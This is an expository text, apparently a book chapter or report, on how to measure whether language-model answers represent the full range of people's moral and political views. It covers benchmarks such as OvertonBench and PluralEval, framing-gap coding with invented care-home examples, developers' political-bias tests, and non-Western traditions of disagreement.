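weighted coverage = Σ p_y, summed over the views y that the answer represents

Here p_y is the share of people in the reference who hold view y.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between coverage and weighted coverage with a question on whether the American government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. Participants held six distinct views. Suppose an answer represents only the demand for stricter laws (held by 61%) and a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms gun rights (5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage is 0.66.

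The unweighted score follows the definition of Overton pluralism. The weighted score penalizes an answer less for missing a view that hardly anyone holds, but it can also be fairly high when an answer leaves out every minority view, so a tester should report both scores.

### How OvertonBench finds the views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark called OvertonBench around these formulas. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 are about American political disputes. The other 45, which people from many countries wrote for an earlier dataset, are about family, work, religion and similar subjects. One of these is close to the care home question: "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

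Each participant got three questions at random, so about 60 people dealt with each one. For every question, they did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

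Software groups people who voted alike, using a method adapted from the online deliberation platform Polis, and keeps the grouping that best separates the clusters. Each cluster counts as a distinct view. Because the clusters are based on votes, two people who word their opinions differently can end up in the same one, and no language model has to decide whether they agree. A view counts as covered if the people in its cluster give the model's answer an average rating of at least 4.

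The clusters seem to capture real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters. The second figure also shows that neighbouring views overlap a good deal.

However, many of the clusters are tiny. The method found an average of 9.6 views on the political questions and 7.1 on the others, which leaves six to eight people per view. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight views, but only 7% of the participants (about four people, or one per view) held those four. The unweighted score counts a view held by one person as much as a view held by forty, although Sorensen and colleagues had in mind views held by a significant part of the population.

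### What the scores show

After adjustment for question difficulty, the eight models, all from late 2024 or 2025, scored between 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.41 (DeepSeek V3). Only Gemma differed significantly from the average, so the ranking of the rest means little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a pooled score, counting a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, so on average nearly a third of the views on a question were not adequately expressed in any answer.

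The models' average weighted score was 0.48. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, so the models' answers don't simply match the majority view either. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than 0.52, at 0.53.

OvertonBench measures whether people are satisfied with how an answer treats their view, as well as whether the view appears, so its results don't show that the answers left out 60% of the views. On the gun control question, seven of the eight models covered none of the six views. Their answers probably mentioned both stricter laws and gun rights, but people on each side felt only partly represented. The threshold adds to this effect. If three people in a cluster of five give an answer the top rating and two give it the lowest, the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing, even though most of the group feels fully represented. A tester who wants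 to know which views are absent also has to read the answers.

A score of 1.0 may also be out of reach for any writer, since a text that pleases one camp can annoy another. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) use a fairer standard in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, which studies creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope or writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They split human responses into two samples of equal size and measured how much of the first sample the second covered, then did the same with an equal number of model responses. The second human sample covered about 89% of the first, while the models covered 35% to 47% on average, depending on the task. A similar test for moral views would have participants rate answers written by people, such as a good journalist's summary of the debate, and judge the models against that score.

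Results also depend on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions but the lowest weighted score on the other questions, and DeepSeek V3 did much better on the other questions than on the political ones. A developer of a family advice service would learn little from a score based on questions about tariffs and policing.

A neutral tone doesn't guarantee good coverage. On the political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that readers in another study had judged more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). The comparison included only seven models, so this could be due to chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral precisely because it leaves out minority views.

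### Views taken from online arguments

Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers use arguments that people have already had. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 English-language Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, splits each comment into claims that each express one opinion, groups claims that express the same view, and summarizes each group. A language model then judges which of these views the tested model's answer expresses.

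Splitting the comments prevents a long comment with four opinions from counting as one view, but the choice of unit changes the score. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of personas, it covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, but coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower for every model. Similarly, an answer about care homes could mention duty, cost and the parent's wishes without stating any position that a person holds, such as that duty comes first and cost is no excuse. A tester should therefore say whether the score counts claims or complete positions.

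PluralEval found that coverage falls when users reveal what they believe. A user who writes "I think a care home would be a betrayal, but what do others say?" can expect a narrower answer than one who asks neutrally. Benchmarks with only neutral questions will therefore overstate the breadth that many users see. One of the study's peer reviewers raised a similar concern that it adds up the views from several generated answers, while a user normally reads one.

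*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also uses Reddit, starting with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models might recognize these posts from training or side with the narrator, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one as a neutral story. They kept only the 1,618 stories that the same model no longer associated with the forum, along with 51,776 human judgments. In a check, readers understood the originals and the rewrites about equally well. But the forum's users judged the originals while the models judged the rewrites, so some of the measured gap may come from details lost in rewriting.

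Ten models judged each story as many times as commenters had. The main measure was the difference between the share of commenters and the share of model replies that called the behavior acceptable. The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models matched commenters well when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the difference for GPT models rose to 0.34, equivalent to 50% of commenters and 84% of model replies calling an act acceptable. According to an earlier version of the study, the models usually settled on "acceptable" in such cases.

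The researchers then sorted the reasons behind the verdicts into 60 moral values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, so a test that only checked whether each popular value ever appears would find almost no gap. But the models' top ten accounted for 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Vocabulary may explain part of this difference, since a model is more likely to write "autonomy" where a commenter writes "it's your life", and a language model extracted the values. But vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The researchers partly closed the gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling, which prompts models with values drawn from people's own reasons.

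Both studies describe the range of disagreement among English-speaking Reddit users. Mundada and colleagues promised their reviewers they would acknowledge the site's demographic skew and treat their results as specific to Reddit.

### What a model can list and what it volunteers

An answer may omit a view because the model never learned it or because it selected others. *Free-list elicitation* helps distinguish these cases. Anthropologists use it to map what members of a group know. They might ask people to name every illness they can think of, then look at which ones come up often and early. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The Choir*, adapted the technique to language models. They repeatedly asked for ranked lists, grouped the items into concepts, and measured how prominent each concept was across models and prompts. On 93 of 100 open-ended prompts, different models agreed more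 than chance would explain. But for the broader prompts, repeated listing revealed stable alternatives below the familiar first answers.

To apply this to care homes, a tester would ask the model for all the views people hold, vary the wording, and continue until new lists add no more views. Suppose the reference has ten views, the model's ordinary answer covers three, and the combined lists cover eight. The model can then produce five views that its ordinary answer omits, while two appear in none of its lists. A better prompt might elicit the five. It probably won't elicit the other two, and giving the model different personas may not either, because Wigler and Tsfasman found that personas shifted the concepts only within a range characteristic of the underlying model.

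Post-training affects how many sides of a question a model's answer presents. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a small Llama 2 model before and after post-training on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, with five answers to each. Before post-training, most answers took one side. Afterwards, most presented both sides, and the five answers resembled one another more. This is compatible with the narrowing of survey answers that Sorensen and colleagues measured. The answers had also become about eleven times as long, so they had far more room to present the other side.

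This is an early result about a model from 2023, and the test could detect at most two sides, so a model that always answers "both" would pass it and still miss most of a debate with nine views. A model can also give both sides without accepting that people will continue to disagree. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT? (2026)* gave four chatbots and 335 people the same survey of value conflicts. The chatbots did more "both/and" reasoning than people but were no more willing overall to preserve differences, and were less willing on some charged issues such as capital punishment.

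### Padded lists and lenient judges

Coverage rewards long answers because an extra view can raise the score but never lower it. A model could score well by listing every opinion it can generate, including ones nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore don't treat the number of views in an answer as evidence of Overton pluralism unless people in the relevant population support those views.

The usual safeguard is *precision*, the share of the views in the answer that also appear in the reference. If an answer lists ten views on care homes and four of them are among the five in the reference, its coverage is 0.80 but its precision is 0.40. Yang and colleagues used a similar check, the share of model responses that fall close to at least one human response. In the task about uses for objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered this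 share from 0.97 to 0.92. Most of the added variety therefore resembled human responses.

Precision can penalize an answer for including a view that is missing from the reference, even though the view may have supporters. A random sample of 60 people has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of missing a view held by 1% of the population. Before calling such a view padding, a tester should ask members of the society whether anyone they know would defend it.

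Researchers must also determine whether an answer expresses a given view, and they often use another model to do this. *Modular Pluralism (2024)* used an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, to count how many listed values an answer reflected in each of 3,132 situations. The lists came from the Value Kaleidoscope dataset. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that this approach checks for predefined values instead of the views people hold, so a perfect score wouldn't show that any population is well represented. They had also tried entailment but dropped it because it failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims.

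PluralEval's judge model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Most of its errors were lenient: it accepted an opinion that was on the same topic as the reference opinion but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge is lenient toward all of them. The leniency would still inflate every score. For example, if a judge recognizes all the views that are present and wrongly accepts a third of those that are absent, an answer that covers four of ten views will score 0.6 instead of 0.4.

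A lenient judge could also hide a cultural skew. "Children should care for their parents out of gratitude" and "children owe their parents care however the parents behaved" are close in topic, but a society may argue about the difference between them. A judge trained on much the same text as the tested model may also miss this difference and credit the model with a view it left out.

OvertonBench has an automated version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how each participant would rate an answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But each ranking behind that figure used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings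 and first in Gemini's predictions. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

The judge also needs human data. For each prediction, it received the participant's written opinion and their ratings of the other seven answers. Averaging those seven ratings was almost as accurate, with a typical error of 0.70 points compared with the judge's 0.66. In a country where nobody has rated any answers, the judge would lack its best evidence, and there would be no ratings to check its predictions against. It can help a developer choose among versions of a model for American users, but it can't replace a first survey in a country such as Nigeria.

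### One answer, two societies

Even with perfect human ratings, a coverage score applies only to the society that supplied the views. In an invented example, Society A has five views on care homes and Society B has six. They share two, so there are nine in total. The model's answer presents four of the nine.

| View | Society A | Society B | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home is best if the family can manage it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
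| Paying for a good care home fulfils the duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parent's own wishes decide | Yes | – | Yes |
| Children owe their parents no care | Yes | – | Yes |
| The state should provide the care | Yes | – | – |
| The eldest son must take the parent in | – | Yes | – |
| All siblings must take equal turns | – | Yes | – |
| Hiring a nurse is acceptable, but a home is not | – | Yes | – |
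| A home is acceptable only when the family lacks the skill | – | Yes | – |

The coverage depends on the reference:

- Society A: 4/5 = 0.80
- Society B: 2/6 = 0.33
- Both societies together: 4/9 = 0.44

A tester who surveys only Society A will report that the model covers most of the debate. A reader in Society B will find that half of the answer is about views outside the local debate and that none of it addresses which child must do what. The combined score of 0.44 shows that some views are missing, but not that most of them come from one society.

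Weighting by prevalence could raise or lower the result for Society B. If 75% of its people hold one of the two shared views, the weighted coverage is 0.75, and the answer serves most readers there tolerably well. If only 15% do, the weighted coverage is 0.15.

OvertonBench has the same limitation as the tester's survey of Society A alone. People from many countries wrote 45 of its questions, but only Americans supplied the views and the ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this, call for samples from around the world and in other languages, and ask readers to treat the scores as "situated measures, not universal truths". A score can mislead when others quote it without saying whose views it was measured against. A developer who trained a model to raise its OvertonBench score would teach it to cover American disagreement, and the score could rise while coverage of Society B stayed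 at 0.33. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study of Overton pluralism by country in their survey, so nobody yet knows how large such gaps are for real models.

A tester repeating OvertonBench in a second country would have to translate it and should also recruit as many people as in the first, because a larger sample includes more rare views, which lowers the unweighted score. To check that an average rating of 4 means the same in both countries, the tester could have each group rate a few answers that local people wrote to express a single view. Each country also needs enough participants. If the 60 people who answer each OvertonBench question were split evenly among 30 countries, the two from each would be far too few to show what people there disagree about.

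## Checking whether the disagreement is described in Western liberal terms

An answer on care homes could include all nine views from the two invented societies but describe them all in the first society's terms. For example, it might present "The eldest son must take the parent in" as "some families restrict their children's choices by making the eldest son responsible". A lenient judge would count the view as included, but few people who hold it would describe it that way.

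Two framings of moral disputes are especially familiar from English-language politics. The first sets individual choice against harm to others or the power of the state. It reduces the care home question to whether a daughter is free to refuse, and leaves out a dispute between two brothers who both accept the duty to care for their mother but disagree about whose house she should live in. The second arranges views from left to right, which makes filial duty a conservative opinion even in a country where voters of every party believe in it.

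Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar contrast in sexual morality. People in WEIRD societies commonly see sexual behaviour as a matter of personal freedom, while people in more community-oriented societies may see it as everyone's concern. A model can mention both groups and still describe the second group only as people who object to personal freedom.

### A procedure for coding an answer

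The tester starts with the prompt, because a model that repeats the opposing sides in a question did not choose them. The tester then divides the answer into separate views and records five things:

1. **Who speaks.** A view may come from someone with a place in the situation (a son, a nurse, a religious scholar), from nobody in particular ("some argue"), or from a group that the answer describes from outside ("in many cultures").
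2. **What counts as a reason.** The coder lists whatever the answer offers in support of each view, such as health, choice, gratitude or God's command.
3. **What the opposing sides are.** Examples are freedom against expectation, left against right, or one sibling's duty against another's.
4. **How duties to kin, God or community appear.** They may be reasons for acting or only "cultural considerations".
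5. **Who judges.** The last sentence often names the person who decides, who may be the user, the parent, the whole family or a religious authority.

For the fourth item, the coder can delete the name of the culture and see whether a reason remains. Without the name, "In many Asian cultures, children are expected to care for their parents" reports an expectation but gives no reason to meet it. "She raised you when you could do nothing for yourself, so you owe her this" gives a reason without naming a culture. The coder should apply the same test to liberal views, since answers seldom present them as a culture's expectations, as in "in Western cultures, people are expected to value independence".

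A simple score compares how the answer treats the two kinds of view:

framing gap = share of choice or welfare views with a reason − share of duty views with a reason

A reason counts only if the view's own supporters would give it. The gap is 1 if the answer gives reasons for every view about choice or welfare but for no view about duty, and 0 if it treats the two kinds of view alike.

Two people should code separately, at least one of them from a society whose views the answer describes. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 sentences about whether a duty appears as a reason, and each uses that code half the time. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 50. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

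κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

If the coders' disagreements follow their backgrounds, the tester should report both sets of codes, because the same sentence may sound like a reason to one coder and a stereotype to the other. Every text has some framing, so the tester also needs a baseline. Local advice columns or recorded family discussions can show how people in that society describe the dispute.

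### One answer coded and rewritten

Here is an invented answer to the question "Is it wrong to put my mother in a care home?":

> There is no single right answer. Many people believe that adults have a right to their own lives, and full-time care can damage your health and career. Others stress your mother's autonomy, since it is her life and her home. Some argue that the state should provide better support, so that no family has to make this choice alone. In many Asian, African and Middle Eastern cultures, children are expected to care for ageing parents at home, and care homes may carry a stigma. Some religious people also see this care as a sacred duty. It is up to you to weigh these factors and decide what is right for you.

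The answer contains five views and mentions three large regions and religion, so it looks broad. The codes show a different pattern:

| View | Who speaks | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may live their own lives | "Many people" | A right, health, career |
| The mother's wishes decide | "Others" | Her autonomy |
| The state should help | "Some" | Relief for families |
| Children should give care at home | Three regions, from outside | None, only expectation and stigma |
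| Care is a sacred duty | "Some religious people", from outside | None |

The answer gives reasons for all three views about choice or welfare but for neither of the two about duty, so the framing gap is 1. It describes the disagreement as one between personal freedom and cultural expectation, and it treats the user as the sole judge.

The same question could have this answer from inside a Confucian family ethic:

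> You owe your mother care, and moving her into a care home does not release you from that. Your family has to settle what caring for her properly now requires. Your elder brother may say that she belongs under his roof, because strangers can feed her without honouring her. Your sister may reply that honouring her includes skill, and that if none of you can lift her safely, keeping her at home protects the family's reputation more than it protects her. Your brother's wife may ask why the nights always fall to her. If you think your brother is wrong, it is right to tell him respectfully, and to tell him again if he does not listen. Your family also needs to know whether your mother is refusing the care home or is afraid of being a burden. If she does go, it would be best to decide before she leaves who will sit with her on which days.

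The brother's argument goes back to the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius. In it, Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, although they also feed their dogs and horses, and asks how the two differ if there is no reverence.

Both answers allow the care home, so a test that compared only their positions would find little difference between them. But the second starts from duty, treats the disagreement as one about what that duty requires, and has the family decide together. It is also narrower, because it leaves out people who deny the duty altogether, as many Dutch respondents do, and offers nothing to a daughter whose mother beat her. A tester should ask people who live by such an ethic whether they recognise themselves in the rewrite, since an outsider can easily produce a more respectful stereotype.

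### How GPT-3 changed the values in its source texts

Changes of framing are easier to see in summaries, because a tester can compare the output with the original text. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report an early experiment of this kind in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. They tested a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and first published the results as a preprint in 2022. The model had received very little of the post-training that later models get, and about 93% of its training data was in English.

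The researchers chose texts from their own countries and languages whose values might conflict with those common in the United States. They then asked for summaries with two of OpenAI's ready-made prompts, "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") and "Summarize for a second grader". The three main cases were:

| Source text | Runs | Kept the values | One altered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
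| Australian firearms law putting public safety above gun ownership | 6 | 4 | Warned of the end of the right to self-defence and urged readers to contact their representatives |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's fantasy of a woman who resists and then submits | 9 | 3 | Said that women are attracted to dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech basing the treatment of refugees on Germany's constitution | 20 | 6 | Called for limits on immigration |

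The values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is less likely to change in this way. Such wording is also common in the training text, which may help by giving the model many similar passages to imitate.

The experiment shows that a summary can reverse the values of its source, but the evidence that the new values were American is weaker. Calls to limit immigration were also part of German politics, and Merkel's own Bavarian allies soon demanded a cap on refugees. To show that the two countries differ, the researchers compare the 32% of Americans who thought immigration increases unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed. Those are opposite answers, so the comparison doesn't show how far apart the countries are. The researchers also did not run American texts through the same procedure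 to see whether those changed less.

GPT-3 may not have been summarising in some runs, because it was trained to continue text and "TL;DR" online often introduces the writer's own opinion. The researchers describe their cases as illustrative, not representative, and the counts in their Merkel categories add up to 21 for 20 runs. The counts therefore don't show how often a 2026 model would do the same. The method is easy to repeat, though, and a tester could have a current model summarise a sermon or a village council's ruling, then apply the five codes to both the original and the summary.

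### Even-handedness between two American sides

Much of the public argument about slanted models concerns American politics. Harrison (2025) describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Agreement across parties makes the finding more credible than a complaint from one side. But the research measured slant only between left and right, which leaves out views that belong to neither party.

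Developers' tests have a similar scope. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 English prompts on 100 topics. The company took the topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from "liberal charged" through "neutral" to "conservative charged". A grading model scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

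OpenAI's test counts covering one side more than another as a fault, so it could in principle penalise an answer that left out filial duty, but only if the grader recognised filial duty as a legitimate view. Even the neutral prompts contain a framing. The neutral question about having children early is "Are young moms happy?", which focuses on the mother's own happiness, though a grandmother might first ask who will help with the baby. OpenAI reported early signs that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions and inferred that the test generalises globally, but its post gives no results by country. Even if models show the same five kinds of bias everywhere, the issues people disagree about may differ between Nigeria and the United States.

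Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of work from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grading model then checks whether the two responses are equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic says it focused on current American politics and did not assess international contexts.

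The material has changed little since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes Anthropic's safety tests, still uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, discusses elections in Brazil as well as the United States but refers back to the bias test of autumn 2025.

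These tests measure fairness to American voters, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But it is misleading to cite a score of 95% as evidence that a model is fair to the world's moral disagreements. A model could get full marks for writing equally good essays for and against public funding of care homes, even if neither essay considered what a younger son owes his parents when the eldest refuses to care for them.

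One of Anthropic's stated aims is for Claude to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This aim would suit a wider test much better. If testers chose the sides locally and people on those sides judged the descriptions, the test would come close to measuring framing directly.

### Beyond two parties, and the few tests of framing itself

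Other researchers have tested models on a wider range of politics. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, by Lim and Röttger (2026), tests models in two languages on issues concerning the United States and China. *Poli-Bias* (2026) responds to the developers' calls for better audits by comparing, along five dimensions, how models treat parties and countries in international conflicts. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews tests with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. One found over 75% agreement with left-wing parties in 2025, and another found that translating the questions from German into English moved a model's position by 3.5 points.

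*POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measures which political views a model will express. The study had models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, both without a role and as eight extreme characters, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. A model's range is the area its answers cover on a chart with an economic and a social axis. It ran from 0.3% of the chart for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and recent models generally covered more than their predecessors. However, the eight characters were drawn from the same chart, and the study did not vary nationality or culture. A larger area therefore shows that a model expresses more positions on these two axes, but not whether it can present disagreements that fall outside them.

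Far fewer studies measure framing directly. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) observes that most studies of political bias detect which side a text takes and neglect how it presents the issue, especially in languages such as Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) is an early exception. It gave models a dilemma and lists of values from several moral perspectives, then asked which perspective justified their answer. The models strongly preferred the Western one. This result covers only models from 2023, and they chose from lists that the researchers had already sorted, so it doesn't show which reasons a model gives unprompted. *One Model, Many Morals* comes closer to showing that, because it reports a model's explanations, which were largely utilitarian, but it covers only a single model.

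Automatic coding would make such tests less work, but the tools may be built on the same framing they are supposed to detect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) acknowledges that its English prompts and its use of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a tool for detecting moral values in text, impose a mainly Western framing. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), classifiers often labelled left-leaning documents "neutral". Human coders may also mistake a familiar framing for neutrality, which is another reason to include coders who don't share that framing.

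### Opinions without people

A list of views can also distort a dispute by leaving out the people in it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* argues that lists turn socially embedded perspectives into statements without a context. For example, three members of a family might say, "Hiring a nurse is acceptable, but a home is not." The brother abroad is offering to pay, the sister-in-law who gets up three times a night is pleading for help, and the mother may be setting a last condition. A coverage test would count this as one view because all three agree with the sentence. But they have different obligations and may disagree when the nurse asks for a day off.

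The proposed alternative is to attach views to roles. A description of a role should include the position, the matters it concerns, its obligations and limits, the evidence its holder may rely on, its relation to other roles, and when its holder should defer, object or refer the matter to someone else. An eldest son, for example, might arrange his mother's care, answer to his siblings for the money, rely on the doctor about her health, and defer to his mother about her daily life. Telling a model to "answer as a Chinese man" supplies a demographic label but no responsibilities.

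The paper draws on the social theorists George Herbert Mead (American), Jürgen Habermas (German) and Pierre Bourdieu (French), and presents its proposal without testing it. Describing views by role also has drawbacks. If an answer assigns duty to eldest sons, it may suggest that daughters have no opinion about it and make the arrangement look more settled than it is. An anonymous list lets a reader consider a reason without first judging the person who gives it. The criticism is therefore strongest where a view depends on someone's place in the family, and weaker for a general claim such as "children owe their parents nothing for being born".

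A view attributed to a named speaker may still be written from an outsider's position. *InsideOut* (2025) had five models write interview scripts set in ten cultures and checked whether the text took an insider's or an outsider's position. GPT-4o wrote as an outsider in only 6.5% of the American scripts, and all five models took the insider's position far less consistently for the other cultures. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but testers could apply the same check to each item in a list of moral views. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that "bias" is the wrong word for such patterns because it implies that the model departs from a neutral point. The paper proposes instead to describe the position that a model, together with its system and user, speaks from. The first item in the coding procedure describes this position for a single answer.

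### How other traditions understand disagreement

Philosophical traditions also differ over who may disagree, how they should do it and what counts as a good outcome. "Weigh these factors and decide for yourself" reflects one view of how a disagreement should end.

Confucian writers connect disagreement with harmony. According to the *Analects*, the exemplary person harmonises with others without becoming the same as them. An ancient commentary, the *Zuozhuan*, compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients, and says that a good minister points out what is wrong in a plan his ruler approves. Chenyang Li builds on this idea in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), arguing that harmony depends on difference and tension. The *Analects* also says that children should correct their parents gently and remain respectful if the parents do not listen. In these examples, the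 people who disagree are unequal, and their relationship continues whoever is right.

African philosophers have written a great deal about consensus. *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics* (1995), by the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, describes councils that talked until everyone could accept a decision. The minority had to suspend their disagreement about what to do but could keep their opinions. In southern Africa, *ubuntu* expresses the idea that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz's *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007) lists among the judgments common in sub-Saharan Africa that it is wrong to make policy in the face of dissent instead of seeking consensus. Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze objected to Wiredu in *Democracy or Consensus?* (1997), partly because he doubted that everyone's interests ultimately coincide, a doubt that a sister who always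 gives way "for the family" would have reason to share.

Islamic law has a long literature on *ikhtilaf*, disagreement among jurists. The ninth-century jurist al-Shafi'i separated questions that scripture settles clearly, where disagreement is forbidden, from those that require interpretation, where it is allowed. In a well-known saying, the Prophet promises two rewards to a judge who reasons his way to the right ruling and one to a judge who tries and errs. Jurists later disputed whether only one of several careful rulings can be correct. An answer within this tradition would name the schools and their evidence, whereas "Some Muslims feel that care is a sacred duty" presents a matter of argument as a feeling.

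Indian philosophy includes explicit theories of debate. The *Nyaya Sutra* distinguishes honest discussion in search of the truth from debate aimed at winning and from attacks by people who defend no position of their own. Jain philosophers hold that reality has many sides, so a statement can be true from one standpoint without being the whole truth. In *The Argumentative Indian* (2005), Amartya Sen cites India's history of public argument and scepticism against the idea that open debate is a Western invention.

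Philosophers' accounts don't show how ordinary families argue. Someone in Chengdu may never have thought about the philosophers' soup analogy, and educated men wrote most of the surviving texts. A tester can use these accounts to add outcome codes, such as "the minority accepts the decision without agreeing", and then ask people whether the new codes describe their own disputes.

### Is the liberal framing a fault?

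Defenders of the usual format can reply that a liberal framing leaves room for illiberal views. "Decide what is right for you" lets the reader choose to follow a parent's wishes or a scholar's ruling, and an answer for readers of many faiths needs some common form. John Rawls's test of which views are reasonable comes from the same concern about how people with deep differences can live together. This is a good reason not to replace the liberal format with a Confucian one for every user. But presenting a duty as one of several options can change its meaning, because its supporters believe it binds people whether or not they choose it. A developer can reduce this distortion while keeping the format. The invented answer could give gratitude and God's command as reasons, which would bring its framing gap to 0, and still leave the decision to the user.

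Another reply is that the language of rights has defenders everywhere. The brother's wife who objects to doing every night shift may well say she has a right to sleep, and telling her that her moral language is foreign would be insulting. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Johnson and colleagues note that critics accuse the declaration of privileging Western liberal values, so its authority doesn't settle the argument.

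*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that many of the questions on which models gave typically WEIRD answers involved views associated with human rights. Training a model to avoid every view that looks WEIRD could therefore remove its support for the people with the least power in a family. Coders should record who appeals to a right and for what purpose, rather than count every such appeal as Western.

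The word "Western" is a weak point in the charge. The main cases in the GPT-3 study concern Australian, French and German texts that supposedly became American, so they are evidence of a difference within the West. Croatians strongly affirm the duty to care for parents, so a Catholic in Zagreb might find the invented answer as alien as a reader in Chengdu would. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting the codes themselves. Others can check a claim such as "Nine in ten answers left the decision to the adult child alone" even if they disagree about what counts as Western.

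## Finding where the skew enters

A developer who learns that a model covers only two of Society B's six views on care homes doesn't yet know what to fix. The other four may be missing from the training corpus. Or the model may have learned them from the corpus and then learned in post-training not to volunteer them. To find the cause, a tester would change one stage of training, keep the rest fixed, and put the same moral questions to both versions of the model:

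| Stage | What differs between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Language mix | How much of the corpus is in each language |
| Quality filter | The rule that decides which pages stay in the corpus |
| Example answers | The people, or the model, who wrote them |
| Ratings | The people who choose between answers |
| Written rules | The principles the developer trains the model to follow |

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model from scratch twice, so the evidence on the first two stages is mostly indirect. Post-training is much cheaper to repeat, and most of the controlled comparisons concern it.

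### Languages and filters

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web, and many developers train models on them. In its August 2026 crawl, 122 languages each accounted for less than 0.1% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable has speaker numbers for only seven of these languages.

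The share of English on the web depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which accounts for multilingual sites, finds that 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English. The share in a training corpus can differ from both figures because developers select from what a crawl collects. English made up a far larger share of GPT-3's training data than of the web by either measure, so a developer's selection can add a great deal to the web's imbalance.

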